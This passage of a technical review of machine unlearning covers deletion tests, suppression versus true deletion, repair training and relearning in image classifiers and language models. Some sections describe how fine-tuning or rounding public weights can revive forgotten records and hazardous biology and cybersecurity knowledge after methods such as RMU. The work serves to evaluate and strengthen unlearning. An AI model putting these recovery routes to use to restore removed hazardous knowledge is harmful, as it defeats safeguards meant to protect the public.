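| Method | Requested deletions flagged (%) | Highest false-alarm rate for a pair to keep (%) |
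|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Retrained | 100.0 | 2.8 |
| SSD | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| One-step influence edit | 63.1 | 70.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| NPO with retained data | 99.9 | 4.8 |

SSD's edits were indistinguishable from no edit. Its threshold may be part of the reason, because the usual α = 10 is close to the maximum of 16 when one record in 16 is to be deleted. But the maximum rises to 256 with 256 pairs, and SSD still did no better than the unedited network. The influence edit, which uses the diagonal Fisher information, often suppressed the wrong pairs too. With 256 pairs, the test flagged only 2.4% of the influence edit's deletions.

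Gradient ascent removed the requested pair but distorted the rest of the distribution. After 80 training steps, fine-tuning with retained data did well on 16 pairs but much worse on 256. Five of the 28 configurations tested handled all 256 pairs, but each needed 800 steps, as many as training the network from scratch.

Even an exact deletion can be missed, depending on what is measured. When the researchers counted colors and shapes separately in the retrained networks' outputs, they detected at most 18% of the deletions, because removing "red circle" still leaves many red shapes and many circles. When they counted color-shape pairs in the same outputs, they detected almost all of the deletions.

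The study also proves a minimum for the number of independent measurements, d, needed to tell n single-record deletions apart with linear scores:

d ≥ n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

Here ρ is the largest response a test may have to the wrong deletion, as a share of its response to the right one. With 256 records and ρ = 0.1, a test needs at least 73 measurements. A few summary figures, such as overall accuracy and average confidence, can't distinguish 256 deletions this reliably.

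A test can also wrongly pass an edit that deletes only part of the requested data. Suppose someone asks a company to remove two photographs and the edit removes only the first. The edit will pass a test that mainly responds to the first photograph. Comparing the result with deletions of unrelated photographs won't expose the mistake, because none of those comparisons removes just one of the two. In the study's theoretical example with 16 records, a linear score could meet the required limit for all 120 possible pairs when the comparisons involved only unrelated records, but for none of them once the comparisons included partial deletions.

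### When suppression is enough

For some purposes, the information can stay in the model. If a company runs an image classifier behind an interface and wants it to stop using one label, a mask is enough, because users see only the answers and cannot round or edit the weights. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that should stop reciting a novel, provided it also refuses when users reword the request. The company should test the version it serves, since a result at full precision may not hold for a 4-bit copy.

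Suppression is much weaker protection once the weights are public. Anyone can round the weights to try to recover the data, which requires neither the deleted text nor further training. A user with some pictures of a masked class can also fit a new output to the unchanged features. For an everyday class this may do little harm, since the features of a retrained network would work nearly as well. The risk is greater for private records and instructions for building weapons, because a model that never learned them may be unable to supply the details. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model through its interface faces a similar risk, even if it keeps the weights private.

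An erasure request raises a different problem, because the company still holds a model shaped by the person's data. Blocking the output makes disclosure less likely but doesn't undo that influence. Batorski and colleagues note that surveys of the field warn against confusing suppressed behaviour, modified weights and guaranteed deletion. Tests can show that an edit has failed, but a developer can guarantee deletion only by retraining or by using a method with a proof, such as certified removal for linear models.

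## What repair training restores, and what it can bring back

Repair training often quickly recovers much of the accuracy lost to an edit. It can also undo the forgetting, even if the repair data contains nothing from the forget set.

### Impair, then repair

Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, built an early method, UNSIR, around a repair step. It removes a class from an image classifier without using any pictures of that class. To forget airplanes in CIFAR-10, the program works in three steps:

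1. It starts from images of random noise and, with the network frozen, adjusts their pixels until the network's loss for the label "airplane" is as high as possible. A penalty keeps the pixel values small.
2. It trains the network for one epoch (one pass through the data) on this noise, labelled "airplane", mixed with 1,000 real images of each retained class. This is the impair step, and its learning rate is high, at 0.02.
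3. It trains for one more epoch on the retained images alone, at a learning rate of 0.01. This is the repair step.

The impair step overwrites what the network had associated with the label. The three steps took under four seconds in total, including 1.1 seconds for the repair. The original training had run for 40 epochs.

UNSIR's impair step involves training, so it is not a one-shot edit. But Tarun and colleagues measured accuracy before and after the repair, so their results show the damage and the recovery separately. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 that started with 77.9% retain accuracy and 81.0% forget accuracy.

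| Learning rate: impair | Learning rate: repair | Retain after impair (%) | Retain after repair (%) | Forget after impair (%) | Forget after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 77.8 | 69.5 | 72.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 24.2 | 41.1 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 69.1 | 76.0 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 70.6 | 70.9 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 64.6 | 19.8 | 9.4 | 0.0 |

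The last three rows use the same impair step, but retain accuracy after that step ranges from 64.6% to 70.6%, so only gaps of more than a few points are informative. One epoch of repair was not enough to restore the network in the third row, whose accuracy had fallen to 24.2%. In the last row, repair at too high a learning rate did more harm than the impair step.

The gentlest repair restored the most accuracy, bringing the network to within two points of the untouched one. In their main tests, Tarun and colleagues used the higher learning rate of 0.01 and ended at 71.1%, compared with 78.3% for a retrained network. Much of that gap may come from the repair setting. The setting made an even larger difference for another network, All-CNN, which ended at 84.2% with the gentle repair and 73.9% in the main test. However, the gentle repair left forgetting incomplete, with All-CNN still recognising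 2.7% of the airplanes.

Repair training can finish making a network forget a whole class. In the first row, the impair step was so weak that the network still recognised 72.1% of the airplanes, but the repair step cut this to 0.8%. None of the repair images were labelled "airplane", so every training step pushed the network towards other labels.

### Why a short repair can be enough

The two-weight model from earlier, with curvatures of 100 and 1, shows how repair can restore accuracy without undoing an edit. There, an edit of length 1, tilted 10° from the flat axis, raised the retain loss by 2.0. Each step of repair training multiplies the remaining displacement along an axis by

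1 − learning rate × curvature

At a learning rate of 0.01, this factor is 0 on the sharp axis and 0.99 on the flat one. A single step cuts the rise in loss from 2.0 to about 0.5, yet the edit keeps more than 97% of its length. Halving the displacement along the flat axis would take about 69 steps. A short repair therefore leaves the forgetting almost intact if it depends on the flat axis, but erases it in the first step if it depends on the sharp one.

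The formula also shows why a high learning rate is dangerous. At 0.1, the factor on the sharp axis is −9, so each step reverses the displacement and makes it nine times as large.

In a real network, repair is quick when the edit leaves the useful features intact, because the later layers only have to adjust how they combine edges, textures and shapes that the network can still detect. If the edit destroys those features, the network must relearn them from whatever retained data is available.

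Retain accuracy depends heavily on the amount of retained data. With only 50 images per retained class, UNSIR's impair step reduced ResNet-18 to 14.0% retain accuracy, and repair raised this to 34.8%. With 500 images, accuracy was 51.1% after the impair step and 64.5% after repair, and with 3,000 it was 72.3% and 74.0%. Both steps use the same images, so more data limits the damage as well as helping the recovery.

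Pre-trained features may reduce the amount of data needed. A ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet forgot 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes using 50 images per retained class, and its accuracy fell from 77.9% to 75.4%. Faces were harder, perhaps because people share many features. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 82.9% after it forgot one person. When it had to forget 20 people, it still recognised 26.0% of their pictures.

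### When the forgotten class dominates the data

Repair has less to build on if most of the training data belonged to the forgotten class. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *GENIU*, tested this by giving one class ten times as many training images as each of the nine others, then deleting it. That class made up just over half of the data. These are the retain accuracies, in per cent, averaged over runs in which each class in turn was the large one:

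| Dataset | Untouched | Retrained | UNSIR | GENIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.9 | 94.1 | 35.0 | 92.9 |
| Clothing | 80.6 | 81.6 | 30.0 | 77.1 |
| Japanese characters | 87.7 | 86.4 | 23.5 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 17.8 | 49.5 |

The explanation in *GENIU* is that the network learned most of what it knew from the large class, so the impair step destroys knowledge the other classes also need and leaves too little for the repair to work with.

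GENIU avoids this in two ways. It trains an image generator alongside the original classifier and later uses the generator to produce one stand-in image, or proxy, for each class. It also combines damage and repair in every training step by raising the loss on the forgotten class's proxy while lowering it on the other proxies.

A further test suggests that the quality of the proxies matters more than combining the impair and repair steps. Run separately, the two steps left 27.0% retain accuracy with proxies made after training, which tend to resemble the large class, and 75.8% with GENIU's own proxies. Combining the steps with GENIU's proxies added only 1.3 points. UNSIR ran at its default settings, and the small CIFAR-10 classes had 500 images each, half of what it normally uses. UNSIR's collapse is good evidence that a standard repair can fail on unbalanced data, but better tuning might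 have improved the result considerably.

### Repair with the old model as teacher

*Learning with Unlearning* uses the model's earlier version to guide the repair. Vahedifar and colleagues compute two Fisher values for each weight, one on the retained data and one on the forget data. They use them to sort the weights into four groups:

- The edit leaves weights that matter mainly to the retained data alone.
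- It gives new random values to weights that matter mainly to the forget data.
- It moves weights that matter to both in the direction that raises the forget loss, after removing the part of each step that would directly change the retain loss.
- Weights that matter to neither remain free for later learning.

The second group made up only 0.06% of the weights on each of the three benchmarks. Few weights were used only for the forgotten knowledge, so this kind of edit needs a repair step.

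The old model serves as the teacher for the repair. It still assigns some probability to the deleted class, so the program removes that class and rescales the rest. Suppose the old model gives a picture of a truck probabilities of 0.7 for "truck", 0.2 for "ship" and 0.1 for "car". With "ship" deleted, the targets become 0.875 for "truck" and 0.125 for "car". These targets still reflect the deleted data, because that data influenced the old model's relative probabilities for the other classes.

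#### Four repairs after the same edit

Vahedifar and colleagues compared this standard repair with three alternatives, each starting from the same damaged model. The first used a retrained model as the teacher, which is useful only as a diagnostic. The second used the correct labels and no teacher. The third was "edit-anchored" repair, but the paper doesn't give an exact rule for how it works.

They judged the results with the record-by-record attack described earlier, which scores about 50 when it cannot distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one. When they deleted a whole class and masked it, the attack scored 48.4 after the standard repair and 47.7 after the model had learned further tasks. Accuracy on the deleted class was zero both times.

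The outcome was worse in a test that deleted data from one participant but kept its label in use. Because there was no class to mask, standard repair moved accuracy on that participant back towards its value before the deletion, and the attack score rose to about 60. Using the retrained model as teacher had a similar effect. That teacher was not trained on the deleted data, so what the old model retained cannot be the only cause, and training on other data with the same label must also contribute.

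Edit-anchored repair lowered the attack score to 50.5, but it did not make the model behave more like a retrained one. Its accuracy on the participant differed from the retrained model's by 14.7 points on average, compared with 9.8 for a combination of existing methods.

When the researchers deleted individual images or subclasses, the old and retrained teachers usually led to similar attack scores, differing by at most two points in six of eight settings. The largest gap was for single CIFAR-10 images in a ResNet-18, where the attack scored 78.6 with the old teacher and 70.3 with the retrained one. Even with the better teacher, the score was still far from 50, either because the edit had removed too little or because training on similar images strengthened the remaining traces.

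### Forgotten images that return

Ordinary fine-tuning on retained data can restore almost everything an unlearning method appeared to remove, as Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They made ResNet-18 classifiers forget 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures in CIFAR-10, choosing unusual ones that are hard for a network to classify unless it has trained on them. A network retrained without those 500 got just under half of them right.

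Several fine-tuning methods came close to that target. One, SCRUB, alternates between pushing the network's outputs on forget images away from the original outputs and training on retained images. Another gives each forget image a random label at every step. The researchers then trained the unlearned networks on the retain set alone for ten epochs at a low learning rate. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained network stayed at about 50% after the same training.

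The unlearned networks must have kept information about the individual pictures, which the extra training made usable again. Getting better at recognising airplanes in general cannot explain the difference, because the retrained network had the same 4,500 other airplanes to learn from and did not improve.

Training on the retained images was especially effective at reviving what the network had forgotten. When Siddiqui and colleagues used new images from the same classes instead, the effect was somewhat weaker. A plausible reason is that the original network fitted the retained and forgotten images together, so training on the retained ones moves the weights back towards values that fit both.

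Repair training can bring back traces of the forgotten data, and this is easy to miss. If the forget set is a random sample, even a network retrained without it classifies nearly all of it correctly, so accuracy on that set is high before and after repair whether or not any trace returns. Quantizing the weights did not revive the forgotten pictures, so an edit that survives quantization may still fail after repair.

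#### Distance from the original weights

Methods that moved the weights further from their original values generally resisted this relearning better. The vulnerable methods had made only small changes.

One of the most resistant methods adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise alone has a norm of about 66. The method resembles a very crude form of Fisher forgetting that doesn't protect important weights, and it relies on a long repair to make the network usable again. Another method trains on retained data while explicitly rewarding distance from the original weights. Both kept more of the forgotten data from returning than SCRUB did.

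Siddiqui and colleagues also tested linear mode connectivity by blending the original and unlearned weights in different proportions and measuring the accuracy of each blend. Two networks are linearly connected if every blend of them stays accurate, and a drop in accuracy along the way is called a barrier. They found a barrier between the original network and the retrained one, and between the original and the networks produced by some of the more resistant methods. They found none between the original and the SCRUB network, so repair training could move the weights back without first making the model worse.

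The distance the weights moved predicted resistance to relearning better than the presence of a barrier did. A method designed to create a barrier did create one, but it moved the weights less than the noise did and was less resistant to relearning.

Distance is also a limited test of forgetting, because the trivial edit with the −10,000 bias moves the weights further than any of these methods while leaving every feature in place. The link between distance and forgetting probably holds because the methods compared spread their changes through the whole network. In UNSIR's tests on airplanes, the edited ResNet-18 ended 164 units from its original weights. All-CNN ended only 41 units away, about half as far as retraining moved it. Both still needed at least 90 epochs on small random samples of the training data to relearn the class fully.

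The networks that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy. Larger weight edits need more repair training, and in these experiments the repair training did not restore all of the lost accuracy.

### Why deleted classes return less easily

Masked repair seems safe in *Learning with Unlearning*, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that training on retained data alone restored accuracy on the forgotten airplanes. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ.

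When a developer deletes a whole class, no retained image has its label. Repair training then lowers the label's score, as in the first row of the UNSIR table, and a mask keeps the old model from raising it. When a developer deletes only some airplane pictures, "airplane" is still a valid label. Training on the retained airplanes raises that label's score, including for deleted pictures whose traces survive in the model. A mask can't prevent this because it can't block the label for one picture and leave it available for others.

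The attack and the accuracy test behind the masked result both measure outputs, where a mask has its greatest effect. They show that repair training did not bring the class back by itself, but they don't show that the model has lost the features it used to recognize the class.

Subclasses fall between the two cases. After *Learning with Unlearning* deleted a subclass from a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, the network still recognised 74.3% of the subclass's images, compared with 24.0% after retraining. Vahedifar and colleagues blame the edit more than the repair. A subclass depends on almost the same weights as its parent class, so the edit had little to remove separately.

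### Collapsed and intact language models

Further training can restore a collapsed language model, but the evidence suggests that this is uncommon. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) made models forget hazardous knowledge, then applied a fixed amount of further training designed to bring that knowledge back. In the table, general accuracy is the score on the MMLU exam, excluding a few subjects related to the hazardous knowledge. Hazardous accuracy is the average score on biology and cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score about 25% on either measure.

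| Model and method | General: original (%) | General: unlearned (%) | General: trained further (%) | Hazardous: original (%) | Hazardous: unlearned (%) | Hazardous: trained further (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, RMU | 65.7 | 64.7 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 29.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama 8B, Adaptive RMU | 65.7 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 26.3 | 56.5 |
| Llama 8B, gradient ascent | 65.7 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 57.0 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
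| Llama 8B, gradient difference | 65.7 | 24.0 | 25.7 | 57.0 | 25.7 | 25.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, gradient ascent | 60.4 | 26.3 | 54.5 | 54.6 | 24.5 | 41.0 |

The Zephyr model in the last row regained more than four fifths of its lost general accuracy and just over half of its lost hazardous knowledge. It was the only collapsed model to recover. The other collapsed Zephyr models and all three collapsed Llama 8B models stayed near chance. Their apparent resistance to relearning is not evidence that the unlearning worked well, because a model that cannot answer ordinary questions cannot answer hazardous ones either.

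RMU and its adaptive variant disrupt the model's internal signals on hazardous text. They left the Llama model working, but further training brought back nearly all of the hazardous knowledge. The same training also repaired collateral damage. RMU had lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 60.0% on related biology questions that the model should still answer, and the extra training returned it to 77.5%.

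These models had unlearned through fine-tuning, so models given one-shot edits may respond differently. Repair on ordinary retained text might also bring back less of the hazardous knowledge than training designed as an attack. Still, a developer who repairs related knowledge should measure the hazardous knowledge again afterwards.

Ataee and Triantafillou also found that hazardous knowledge returned more strongly in models whose Fisher values on hazardous text had changed more. This does not contradict the finding that distance protects image classifiers, because Fisher values measure how sensitive the model's output is to changes in its weights, not how far the weights have moved. Part of the pattern is trivial, because a model that unlearning barely changed has little knowledge to regain.

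### Corrections without training

A developer can reverse some of the damage without any gradient steps, most simply by scaling the edit back. If the edit changes the weights from W to W + P, a developer who has kept P can use W + sP instead, with s between 0 and 1. Under the quadratic approximation, s = 0.5 cuts the rise in retain loss to a quarter, but it also halves the direct effect on the data to forget.

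Scaling back works well for an edit that was stronger than necessary, such as a GROM edit on the steep part of its strength curve. It is riskier for Unmerge, which relies on over-correction. In the earlier example with the label "oak", reducing the strength from 1.67 to 1 would bring back the forgotten class. When GROM edits several layers in turn, scaling all the changes together differs from computing a weaker edit, because GROM fits each layer to the inputs that result from the previous changes.

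The blending experiments by Siddiqui and colleagues suggest another limit on scaling back. A scaled-back model would work where accuracy stayed high between the original and unlearned weights, but where accuracy dropped in between, a model halfway could be worse than either. Scaling back is therefore unsuitable for a network that has moved far and then had a long repair.

#### Recomputing normalisation statistics

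In a network with batch normalisation, a developer can pass retained images through the edited model and record the new mean and spread of the signals. This needs no labels or gradients. In the earlier example, where an edit raised a signal's average from 1 to 3, the network would then subtract 3 instead of 1.

This correction can also undo an edit. Suppose an edit multiplies all the weights entering a channel by 0.01, so the signal's mean and spread both shrink to a hundredth of what they were. The channel hardly varies between images under the old statistics, but with new ones the network divides by the smaller spread and restores the signal almost exactly. Only changes that normalisation doesn't cancel survive, such as weaker outgoing weights or a different balance among the incoming ones.

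The same thing can happen during repair training, because standard training software updates these statistics as it runs. To find out how much of a recovery comes from them, one would have to recompute the statistics and measure both accuracies before training the weights.

#### Removing noise from a weight change

*Spectral Unforgetting* (May 2026) restores abilities that a language model lost through fine-tuning. It breaks the total weight change into patterns of different strengths and prunes those it treats as noise. In every combination of model and task that the researchers ranked, the first two matrices of the feed-forward blocks had the most noise. When fine-tuning had done only mild damage, any reasonable choice of layers to repair gave similar accuracy on other tasks.

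The closest use in unlearning for a filter that keeps the strongest patterns would be to clean a task vector, which also comes from fine-tuning, before subtracting it. The filter is less promising for projection edits and GROM. Their damage comes mainly from deliberate changes along directions that the retained data also uses, and the filter would probably keep that damage.

### What repair costs

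The amount of computing needed depends on how much the developer expects the repair to do. UNSIR's single epoch took about a second on a small network. Siddiqui and colleagues gave every unlearning method 100 epochs, a third of the 300 used for the original training. However, they report that their own methods already resisted relearning better than the others after one epoch. For a large language model, even one pass through a broad sample of retained text would take far longer than GROM's edit, which takes at most two minutes.

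Repair also requires data that the developer may not have or may not want to keep. Storing other people's records in order to delete one person's creates its own privacy risk. Storing a generator instead of the data can take less space. GENIU's generator took 6.1 megabytes for CIFAR-10, compared with 169 for the images. But it has to be trained together with the original classifier, so a company cannot add it after the first deletion request arrives.

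Older data sometimes adds little to repair training. In one test of *Learning with Unlearning*, a network learned five groups of classes in turn, with one class deleted after the third group. Its final accuracy was 73.7% with 2,480 stored images from the first three groups and 72.6% with only the data available at the time of the deletion request. Accuracy on the deleted class stayed at zero in both cases. Language models are harder to repair because a small sample of text can guide the repair of only a few of their abilities.

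If a repair uses the old model as teacher, the company must keep a copy of that model, including whatever it learned from the deleted data, until the repair is finished. Meanwhile, it must serve either the damaged model or the old one. It must also repeat its forgetting tests after the repair, because the earlier tests were not run on the model that users will receive.
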